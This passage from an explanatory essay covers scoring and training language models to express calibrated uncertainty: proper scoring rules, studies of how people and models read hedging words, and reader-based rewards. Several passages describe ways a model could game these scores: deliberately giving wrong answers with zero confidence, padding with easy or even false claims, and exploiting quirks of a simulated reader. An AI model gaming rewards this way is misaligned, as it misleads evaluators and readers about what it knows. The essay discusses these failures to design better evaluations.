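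The damage did not always last. At a ratio of 2, one model called 80% of correct programs correct before training and 79% after 100 steps, while another went from 74% to 78%. One of the two had dropped to 65% during training. The tasks involve verdicts instead of hedges, but the same kind of spillover could lead a model rewarded for hedging doubtful claims to start hedging the ones it knows. An evaluator who looked only at the average reward would miss this, and would need to check separately how often the model hedges its right answers.

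## Turning hedging words into probabilities

With fixed points, an evaluator has to choose a reward and a penalty for every wording. Another method is to assign each hedge a single probability, such as 0.7 for "probably", and use a formula to score that probability against the truth. The formula should be a proper scoring rule, which means that speakers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

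### Two proper scoring rules

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. If q is the probability and a is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

Brier score = (q − a)².

The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of 1.0 to an unhedged claim, 0.7 to "probably" and 0.3 to "possibly".

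| Wording | Probability | Penalty if false | Penalty if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Probably | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Possibly | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

"Probably Chicago" then counts as about half an error and "possibly Chicago" as about a tenth of one. Unlike the half-error rule, the Brier score also penalizes hedging a true claim, and the penalty grows as the hedge expresses less confidence.

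To see why honesty pays, suppose a speaker believes a claim with probability p and reports q. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The speaker's choice of q doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when q equals p, so misreporting raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap between belief and report. For a model that is 99% sure of a claim, the expected penalty is 0.01 if it states the claim flatly and 0.09 if it says "probably".

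The squaring is essential because it removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and a, a model that was 70% sure would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0.

The logarithmic score is −log q for a true claim and −log(1 − q) for a false one. With natural logarithms, "probably" gets a penalty of 0.36 on a true claim and 1.20 on a false one, and "possibly" gets the reverse. The expected penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), so the penalty falls until q reaches p and rises after that, which again makes honest reporting best.

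The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most near certainty. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty for a false claim at q = 1 is infinite, so one such error would outweigh everything else in a long answer. Reading unhedged claims as 0.99 reduces that penalty to 4.6, and reading them as 0.999 reduces it to 6.9. This makes prose difficult to score, because there is no agreed probability for an unhedged claim.

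### Which number belongs to which word

Both proofs assume that the speaker chose the number. When a model writes "probably", the evaluator converts the word to a number such as 0.7, and the guarantee of honesty holds only if that conversion was available to the model when it wrote the answer.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls a March 1951 intelligence estimate from his time at the CIA that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the chairman, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20%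 to 80%. If no attack came, the Brier penalty for the phrase would be 0.04 on the lowest reading and 0.64 on the highest.

Kent and a colleague responded with a table. They first tried eleven phrases, decided that their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions, and settled on five levels between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
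| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent put "we believe" in the same bracket as "probable" and hoped that readers would treat "we think" the same way. He wanted to reserve "possible" for things that were neither certain nor ruled out, and whose odds the analyst could not estimate. Under that definition, "possibly Chicago" has no probability to put into the formula. Kent acknowledged that people also use "possible" for low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. Reading it as 0.3 captures only this everyday sense.

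A later survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The worst case is "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret it for probabilities between 17% and 89%, with an average of 42%. Other studies give quite different typical values, such as 37% and 60%. Under squared-error scoring, a false claim with "possibly" would get a penalty of 0.14 if the word is read as 37% and 0.36 if it is read as 60%.

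Readers can interpret the same hedging word very differently, even where the averages look reasonable. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on such words. "Very likely" averaged 84%, but answers varied widely between and within studies. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several reviews, each person is fairly consistent but differs from others. One person might take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some studies cast doubt on even that consistency, because interpretations shift with context.

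In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study from Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters read "likely" as 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance of triggering an avalanche may well seem high to someone who plans to ski the slope. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A dictionary compiled from sentences about rain or aircraft might therefore be wrong for biographies or medical advice.

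If readers take "probably" to mean anything from 0.5 to 0.9, the penalty for a false claim ranges from 0.25 to 0.81, and the penalty for a true one from 0.25 down to 0.01. Averaging over many claims narrows this range considerably. If a model says "probably" 100 times and is right 70 times, its mean penalty is 0.21 when "probably" is read as 0.7, and 0.25 when it is read as 0.5 or 0.9. That difference can still change a ranking. A second model that answers the same questions without hedging and gets 77 right has a mean penalty of 0.23, so it ranks below the first model if "probably" is read as 0.7 and above it if the reading is 0.5 or 0.9.

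### How language models read the words

When the grader is a language model, it matters whether models attach the same numbers to hedging words as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people about 14 phrases. Participants read about a speaker who believed, for example, that it was likely that her boss had two pets, and estimated how probable the speaker thought this was. The researchers chose statements that nobody could check, so that participants' own knowledge wouldn't influence their answers. They then put similar questions to ten language models, and seven gave broadly human-like numbers. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) lists the study's human values, including 80% for "likely", 70% for "probable" and 60% for "possible".

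The models did worse on statements that can be checked, such as which city is the capital of Peru. Whether the statement was true affected the probability they assigned to the same hedging phrase much more than it affected people's answers. The models tended to give a higher probability when they judged the statement true, although the question was how confident the speaker was.

In a grader, this bias would make hedged answers look better than they are. Suppose "probably" should count as 0.7, but a grader given the correct answer reads it as 0.8 on true claims and 0.6 on false ones. The penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.04 when the claim is true and from 0.49 to 0.36 when it is false. The evaluator can avoid this by having the grader only identify the hedge, then taking the probability from a fixed table.

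Newer models interpret isolated words quite consistently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, eleven expressions without any surrounding statement. They compared the answers with norms that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people, and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

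Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked separately what number the word stood for. On average, the two numbers differed by 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The small model Mistral-7B was off by 27 points, which is worse than the 25 it would average by always answering 50. A strong recent model could therefore supply usable probabilities for most hedging words, though probably not for "possible".

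### How language models use the words

A model may assign "very likely" the same probability as people do and still use it for answers that are often wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used earlier research to compile a dictionary of the probabilities people assign to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. They built a second dictionary for a model by prompting it to answer questions using these expressions and finding the probabilities that best predicted which answers were right, as measured by the logarithmic score.

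The two dictionaries differed substantially for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions:

| Expression | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The individual fitted values look unreliable. Three expressions received exactly 0.355, and a value of zero for "likely" would mean that the word appeared only with wrong answers, so the model probably used some of these expressions only a few times. Results for whole sets of questions are better evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the human dictionary had an AUROC of 0.41 for GPT-4o, which means that it tended to give wrong answers slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. The fitted dictionary raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

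A fitted dictionary can help predict when a particular model is wrong, but evaluators shouldn't use one to grade that model. Suppose a model writes "very likely" on claims that are true 36% of the time. If the grader reads the phrase as 0.36, the average penalty is 0.23 and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the grader uses the human reading of 0.85, the average penalty is 0.47. The extra 0.24 is the square of the gap between 0.36 and 0.85, and it reflects a fault in the model, because readers would expect those claims to be true far more often than they are.

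### Phrases as distributions

If readers disagree about what a word means, an evaluator can record the range of their interpretations instead of only the average. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The distribution for "maybe" might be broad and centred on 0.5, while the one for "likely" would be centred on a higher value. The paper uses beta distributions, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, and fits them to surveys of what people take each phrase to mean.

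They then generalize a standard measure, the expected calibration error. The usual version sorts claims into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and averages the gaps, so a score of zero means perfect calibration. Their version spreads each claim over several bins in proportion to its probability distribution, so a "likely" claim might count mostly towards the bins around 0.7 and a little towards those around 0.5 and 0.9.

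The same idea changes the Brier score. If the grader draws a number from a distribution with mean m and variance v, the expected penalty is

(m − a)² + v.

A phrase that readers interpret in many ways therefore gets a larger penalty than one with the same average interpretation that readers agree on. Wang and colleagues' example for "maybe" has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05, so its penalty is 0.30 whether the claim is true or false, compared with 0.25 for "a 50% chance". This seems fair if the aim is to communicate, since some readers will infer a probability that the speaker didn't intend. It also rewards a model for using clear expressions.

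Wang and colleagues tested their method on 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair included a radiologist's description of a chest X-ray and a report on a more detailed CT scan, which showed whether the description was right. Radiologists were generally underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis, which fits the CheXpert study's suggestion that "possible atelectasis" often means the most likely explanation. For fluid in the lungs, the method recommended replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may".

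The researchers also had language models answer questions and state their confidence either as a number or by choosing from twelve phrases. GPT-4o had written the phrases and given each one a probability distribution. Its calibration error on SciQ was 0.18 with numbers and 0.07 with phrases. On *TruthfulQA*, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, it was 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 with phrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were also better calibrated with phrases. So a phrase isn't necessarily a worse signal of confidence than a number. But the models were less well calibrated when the researchers took the phrases and their distributions from a survey of people, which matters because people have to read the answers.

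### Agreed vocabularies

Some organisations assign probability ranges to hedging words in advance, so readers don't have to guess what the words mean. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three such scales. "Likely" means 66–100% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and 60–90% in NATO's intelligence doctrine. An evaluator would still have to pick one number from the range, because the penalty for a false "likely" claim ranges from 0.44 to 1.00 under the IPCC's definition and from 0.36 to 0.81 under NATO's.

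If the prompt gives the probability that the evaluator assigns to each hedging word, the coarseness of the words matters very little. Suppose the evaluator adopts EFSA's range for "likely" and scores the word as the midpoint, 0.78. A model with 66% confidence that uses "likely" overstates its confidence by 0.12, which adds about 0.014 to its expected penalty. Without an agreed vocabulary, a model might use "probably" to mean 0.9 while the evaluator reads it as 0.5. The added penalty is then 0.16, more than ten times as large. Most of the problem with scoring hedging words therefore comes from disagreement about what they mean, and listing the meanings in the prompt would remove much of it.

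The IPCC's conversion table gives the grader a fixed probability range for each term, but readers often interpret the terms differently. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations matched the official ranges poorly, and that showing them the table helped only slightly. People took high-probability terms to mean something less likely than the table specifies, and low-probability terms to mean something more likely. A model that followed the table perfectly could therefore score well and still mislead readers.

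Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", raised a similar objection. They thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent conceded that many readers were probably poets too and would miss the precise meaning, however carefully the writer chose the words.

Another option is to print the probability range beside the word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) included this format in an experiment with 924 people, using phrases such as "very unlikely (05–20%)" from the scale that American intelligence agencies use. If a model wrote its hedges this way, the grader would have much less to interpret.

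### Training models on the numbers they state

A model can also state a single number itself, which removes the need for a dictionary. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to reason about a question, give an answer and then give a confidence q. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)².

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.7 scores 0.91, and a wrong one scores −0.49. The first term, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is necessary because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, allow this. They prove that with both terms, a model does best by giving the answer it considers most likely and reporting its true confidence.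 If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average score is p², so a more likely answer scores higher on average.

The logarithmic score does not work in this role because its penalty has no upper limit. If a model assigns its best answer a 50% probability of being correct, giving that answer with 50% confidence has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would get a higher score, 0, by naming a city that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

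The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often have to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
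|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained on correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the other datasets, ordinary training made calibration worse, while training with the Brier term roughly halved the original error. Results were similar when the researchers trained on mathematics problems. Accuracy was 72.7% with the Brier term and 72.9% without it, and calibration error was 0.10 with the term and 0.26 without it.

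The reward reduced error much more than the instructions did. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09, even without that analysis.

An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1 on the other sets, as if it had said both "probably Chicago" and "probably St. Louis". The reward also gives a model no reason to abstain if abstaining earns 0, because p² is never negative. A model with a 5% chance of being right would still answer with low confidence, like a student who guesses at the lowest level in certainty-based marking.

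Several projects build on this reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the approach to reasoning about a distribution of answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) keeps the aim of calibration but replaces the written number with a differentiable readout, a value that training can adjust directly.

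None of this teaches a model when to write "probably", but a model with well-calibrated probabilities could use an agreed vocabulary to convert them into words, with little loss from rounding.

### When the model chooses the claims

Damani and colleagues' models give one answer and one confidence for each question, so every model is scored on the same questions. Proper scoring rules depend on this because they give a model its best expected score for reporting its true confidence in a given claim, but they don't determine which claims it should make.

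A model that writes freely can improve its average score by adding easy claims. Suppose it writes a biography of a little-known chemist that makes five hard claims, each with a calibrated confidence of 60%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.24 per claim. If the model adds ten claims with a calibrated confidence of 99%, such as that she was a scientist and that she worked with chemicals, the expected average falls to about 0.09, even though the model has no more information about her and its confidence in the hard claims is unchanged.

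The added claims can lower the average penalty even if they are false. A model could list ten cities where the chemist was "possibly" born, one of them correct. If "possibly" is read as 0.3, the average penalty is 0.13, lower than the 0.21 the model could expect from naming one city with an honest "probably".

Adding up the penalties instead of averaging them creates the opposite problem, because every doubtful claim increases the total and a blank page gets the best possible score, 0. Adding up Damani and colleagues' reward would encourage padding, as adding up fixed points does. To compare models fairly, the evaluator has to fix the list of propositions before any model writes, for instance by asking a reader of each text the same questions.

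## Scoring what a reader comes to believe

An evaluator can choose questions beforehand and have a reader of each text answer them. The score then depends on what the reader believes after reading, so a hedge affects it only by changing those beliefs. The aim is linguistic calibration, meaning wording that lets readers form calibrated probabilities.

### From a single answer to a passage

The term "linguistic calibration" first had a narrower meaning. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues asked whether the doubt a chatbot expressed matched the chance that its answer was wrong. They gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a chatbot built for casual conversation, and had people label each answer for correctness and confidence. BlenderBot got about 5% of the questions right, and even its confident answers were right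 only 13.7% of the time.

The researchers then trained a second model, the calibrator, to predict from BlenderBot's internal state whether an answer was right. They also trained BlenderBot to rewrite an answer with a chosen level of confidence, and had it sound confident only when the calibrator estimated a more than 37.5% chance that the answer was right. The share of confident answers that were right rose to 38.9%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 5%.

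BlenderBot achieved this by hedging almost everything. Among 3,793 test answers, the number of confident ones fell from 1,062 to 72, so the number that were both confident and right must have fallen from about 145 to 28. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a chatbot that is wrong 95% of the time, but a measure based only on confident answers doesn't penalize hedging right ones.

This version of linguistic calibration also requires a single answer with a single level of confidence, which a biography doesn't have. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines linguistic calibration in terms of the reader instead of the text. Under this definition, a model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its passages enable that reader to make calibrated forecasts about related questions, so the same passage can be calibrated for one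 reader and not for another.

The motivation for scoring a reader's beliefs comes from decision theory. A doctor who reads a generated case note may have to choose a treatment based on how likely she thinks each diagnosis is. If her probabilities are calibrated, she can correctly estimate how much harm to expect from each option, even when the model that wrote the note could not identify the diagnosis.

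### Scoring the reader's forecast

Band and colleagues score a passage in four steps:

1. They take a question with a known answer and turn it into an open request, such as "Write a paragraph about the city that hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics."
2. The model writes a passage.
3. A reader sees the passage and the original question, ignores any outside knowledge, and assigns a probability to each possible answer.
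4. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

The score is log f(x, z)_y, where f(x, z) is the reader's forecast given question x and passage z, and y is the right answer. This applies a proper scoring rule to the reader's forecast instead of to a probability stated in the model's output.

Suppose a reader takes an unhedged statement to be 98% certain and "probably" to mean 70%, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over ten other cities. The table shows the penalty (the score with its sign reversed) for several passages about the 1904 games.

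| What the passage contains | Reader's probability for St. Louis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis hosted the games | 98% | 0.02 |
| Probably St. Louis | 70% | 0.36 |
| Probably Chicago, but possibly St. Louis | 25% | 1.39 |
| No host city | 9% | 2.40 |
| Probably Chicago | 3% | 3.51 |
| Chicago hosted the games | 0.2% | 6.21 |

The hedge on Chicago reduces the penalty by 2.71 because it leaves the reader more open to the right answer. The needless hedge on St. Louis adds 0.34 to the penalty. For this reader, then, a model should hedge whenever its chance of being right is below about 89%. Excluding the passage that names both cities, the passages fall in the same order as in OpenAI's ranking of outcomes. Here the order follows from how the reader interprets the words, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose point values.

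The passage that names both cities scores higher than saying nothing, even though its main claim is false. A reader who remembers St. Louis as a possibility has learned something, and counting true and false claims would not measure that.

### Training in two stages

Band and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 2 7B, which rarely expresses calibrated doubt on its own. In the first stage, they sampled eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests. They used Claude 2 to merge each set of eight into one paragraph that stated a confidence in each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. Training on these summaries taught Llama 2 to write sentences such as "I estimate a 75% chance".

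The second stage used the reader's score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Asking people or Claude to read every passage would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two small models to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the possible answers in a passage, and the other gives each a probability. The reward also penalizes the model being trained for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour, which makes it harder for that model to exploit quirks in the two small models.

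Unlike the reader in the Olympics example, this imitation reader, as Band and colleagues define it, gives zero probability to any answer the passage doesn't mention. They raise a zero to 0.0001 to keep the penalty finite. Neither "Chicago hosted the games" nor "probably Chicago" mentions St. Louis, the correct answer, so both incur a penalty of 9.21. The reward also deducts five times the amount by which the listed probabilities differ from 100%. If the reader takes "probably" to mean 70%, "probably Chicago" loses another 1.5 points and scores worse than the unhedged claim. The hedge reduces the penalty only if the passage also names St. Louis.

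The reward is therefore higher for passages that list several candidates with percentages, and the trained model writes this way. When asked about the classic book in which a boy hides in a barrel of apples, it gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and any other book 5%. A short-answer grader might penalize such a list, but a reader can use it because the percentages show which candidate the model assigns the highest probability.

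### Accuracy and calibration

The main baseline is the same Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to be correct, with no reward for expressing doubt. The next table gives accuracy and calibration error for that baseline and for the new model after each stage. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the reader's top answer was right. The training questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. SciQ (science exam questions) and BioASQ (biomedical questions) test whether the skill transfers.

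| Test | Trained to be correct | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3%, 0.37 | 61.0%, 0.17 | 64.7%, 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6%, 0.40 | 57.4%, 0.16 | 60.1%, 0.12 |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.1%, 0.44 | 54.9%, 0.31 | 56.9%, 0.21 |
| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0%, 0.62 | 38.5%, 0.39 | 38.9%, 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9%, 0.60 | 44.5%, 0.30 | 46.8%, 0.27 |

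The measure itself accounts for part of the large gap between the baseline and the new model. The baseline doesn't express doubt, so the simulated evaluation treats it as 100% confident in everything, and its calibration error equals its error rate. Almost any sensible hedging would give a lower calibration error. Band and colleagues also find that their model uses a wide range of confidence levels, which roughly match its accuracy at each level. Calibration error alone wouldn't show this, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence could also score low.

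Comparing the two stages is a better test of the reader-based reward, because both versions of the model hedge. The second stage reduced calibration error on every test and slightly raised accuracy. But the error on BioASQ was still large, at 0.34, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia can still badly mislead someone with a medical question.

Band and colleagues report calibration error instead of the logarithmic score they trained on, because the logarithmic score becomes infinite if a reader assigns zero probability to the right answer. Calibration error does not measure how much the reader learned. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 prompted without examples had a worse calibration error than the trained Llama model (0.22 against 0.11), but it led the reader to the right answer 78% of the time.

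The biography test used Claude instead of a reader in the usual sense. Claude split each biography into claims, gave each one a probability using a table of phrases as a guide for verbal hedges, and checked it against Wikipedia. The model being tested again chose which claims to make, so it could improve its score by making easy ones. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy after the first stage partly to a larger share of claims that were less precise but still correct.

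The biographies also show that expressing doubt doesn't always help. The baseline called the racing-car designer Rory Byrne British. The linguistically calibrated model wrote that it believed he was British and was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is South African, so a reader asked for his birthplace would probably have divided most of the probability between two wrong countries.

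### Training with a simulated listener

Band and colleagues ask the reader for probabilities. A simpler method is to ask only whether a listener would accept the answer. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used this method to train models. A speaker model gave ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a listener model judged from the wording whether to accept each reply. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text because the listener had trouble following an instruction to ignore what it already knew.

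They then built pairs of replies to the same question and trained the speaker to prefer the better one. The best replies were right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, which counted equally. Right answers that it rejected came next, and wrong answers that it accepted came last. A hedge that leads the listener to reject an answer therefore raises the rank of a wrong answer and lowers the rank of a right one.

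This ranking overvalues warnings. It ranks a rejected false answer at least as high as an accepted true one, although the listener has learned only not to trust one answer. If two replies both sound doubtful and only one is right, the ranking even places the wrong one higher. In practice, however, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that accuracy on the questions the models attempted stayed roughly the same.

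After training, the listener's confidence better separated the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC of that confidence rose from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it to only 0.58. Yona and colleagues find a similar range for models' own confidence signals, and 0.74 is already within it, so better wording alone may not raise the AUROC much further. The model also declined about 25% of the questions, up from 1%, although no training example contained an abstention.

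Five people then judged answers to 100 questions, and the researchers excluded questions the judges could already answer. Of the replies that didn't give the right answer, the judges accepted 32 of 42 from the original model and 17 of 41 from the trained one. Of the replies that did, they accepted 31 of 37 from the original model and 30 of 37 from the trained one. The sample is small, but it suggests that training the model made people more selective, rather than just more suspicious of every answer.

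Besides changing how it hedged, the trained model added details and sounded more authoritative when it was right. It once explained its answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "Duh." A grader that checked only for words like "probably" would miss these cues, although readers may rely on them just as much.

Later work has the same general aim. LoVeC uses reinforcement learning to improve the confidence that models verbalize in long texts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) cites both LoVeC and LACIE.

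### How people respond to hedges

These methods assume that readers notice hedges and adjust their beliefs to match. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relying on the Unreliable* with a game in which an AI agent called Marvin helped people with difficult questions about capital cities. In the first experiment, 25 people saw only how Marvin's reply began, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings about 90% of the time and on uncertain ones about 10% of the time. They relied on openings without any marker, such as "The answer is", about as often as on "I'm certain".

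This is evidence for treating an unhedged claim as highly confident, as most scoring methods do. It is weaker evidence that readers use hedges to form graded probabilities, because participants had only two options and disagreed about some phrases that fell between certainty and doubt.

In further experiments, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback. Relying on a right answer earned 1 point, relying on a wrong one lost 1, and looking up the answer earned 0. When Marvin expressed confidence only in right answers and doubt only in wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time. Two other groups saw five badly worded answers in the first 20 rounds, then 30 rounds with accurate wording.

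| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices in early rounds | Right choices in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

The needless hedges did more damage at first, but people recovered from them completely. The confident errors had a lasting effect, and people who saw them also became more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. A score that treats each claim separately does not capture these later effects. If the result holds outside a trivia game with 25 people per group, it is a reason to penalize confident errors more than their immediate effect on a reader's forecast would justify.

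Real hedges separate right answers from wrong ones less neatly. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. The other two saw hedges on a random half of the answers. One saw first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

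First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People who saw them also answered more questions correctly than people who saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from fewer people following the system's wrong answers, although some still did. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. A dictionary that assigned the same probability to first-person and impersonal hedges would miss a difference that may affect readers.

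Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more careful in a setting where half the answers were wrong and other sources were available. If a model is right 95% of the time, the same caution could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence should avoid some of that loss. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in them. From the responses they had already collected, they then selected explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence in each answer. With these explanations, people's confidence was better calibrated for all three models and better separated right answers from wrong ones.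 Statistical support for this second improvement was strong for two models and moderate for the third. People were still generally less well calibrated than the models. Because the explanations were selected after the fact, the result estimates what a model could achieve by choosing its wording this way.

### Preference data that disfavours hedges

Readers may benefit from hedges and still dislike them. This matters because developers often train chatbots with a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer.

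Zhou and colleagues paired questions about capital cities with different reply openings and scored them with OpenAssistant's open-source reward model. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the scores for complete replies could differ. Still, the penalty for uncertain openings is large, and training a chatbot with this reward model would encourage it to drop its hedges whether or not its answers were right.

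The human preference datasets used to train the reward model show a smaller bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison didn't control for accuracy, so people may have rejected some hedged texts because the answers were worse. Models in the GPT and Llama 2 families also used more uncertain phrases than confident ones before preference training, and fewer afterwards. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models may behave differently.

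One advantage of basing a reward on the reader's forecast is that the reward doesn't depend on whether the reader enjoyed the text. A reader may prefer "Chicago hosted the games" to "probably Chicago, but possibly St. Louis" even if the first answer leaves them worse informed. A developer who also rewarded reader preference would have to decide how much accuracy in the reader's beliefs to give up for a more pleasing style.

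### Which reader should count

If readers interpret a hedge differently, the evaluator can average their forecasts and score the result, or score each forecast and average the scores. Suppose two people read "probably Chicago" as the host of the games, and one gives Chicago a 50% chance and the other 90%. If Chicago was not the host, their logarithmic penalties are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. Their average forecast of 70% has a penalty of only 1.20. Scoring each reader separately is better because neither reader holds the average belief, and the second was misled.

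The evaluator also has to decide who the readers are. No wording will mislead someone who already knows that St. Louis hosted the games, so Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they knew, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded such cases. Both choices seem right for a general test, because people who don't know the answer depend most on the model. A medical model may need separate scores for doctors and patients. Zhou and colleagues recruited only people in the United States and warn that people elsewhere may interpret the same hedges differently.

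A reader-based score can penalize a model for a reader's mistake, as when someone reads "possibly Chicago" and wrongly concludes that Chicago hosted the games. The penalty makes sense if the aim is to reduce false beliefs, but less sense if the aim is to judge whether the model hedged appropriately. That judgment requires a separate measure of the model's own confidence.

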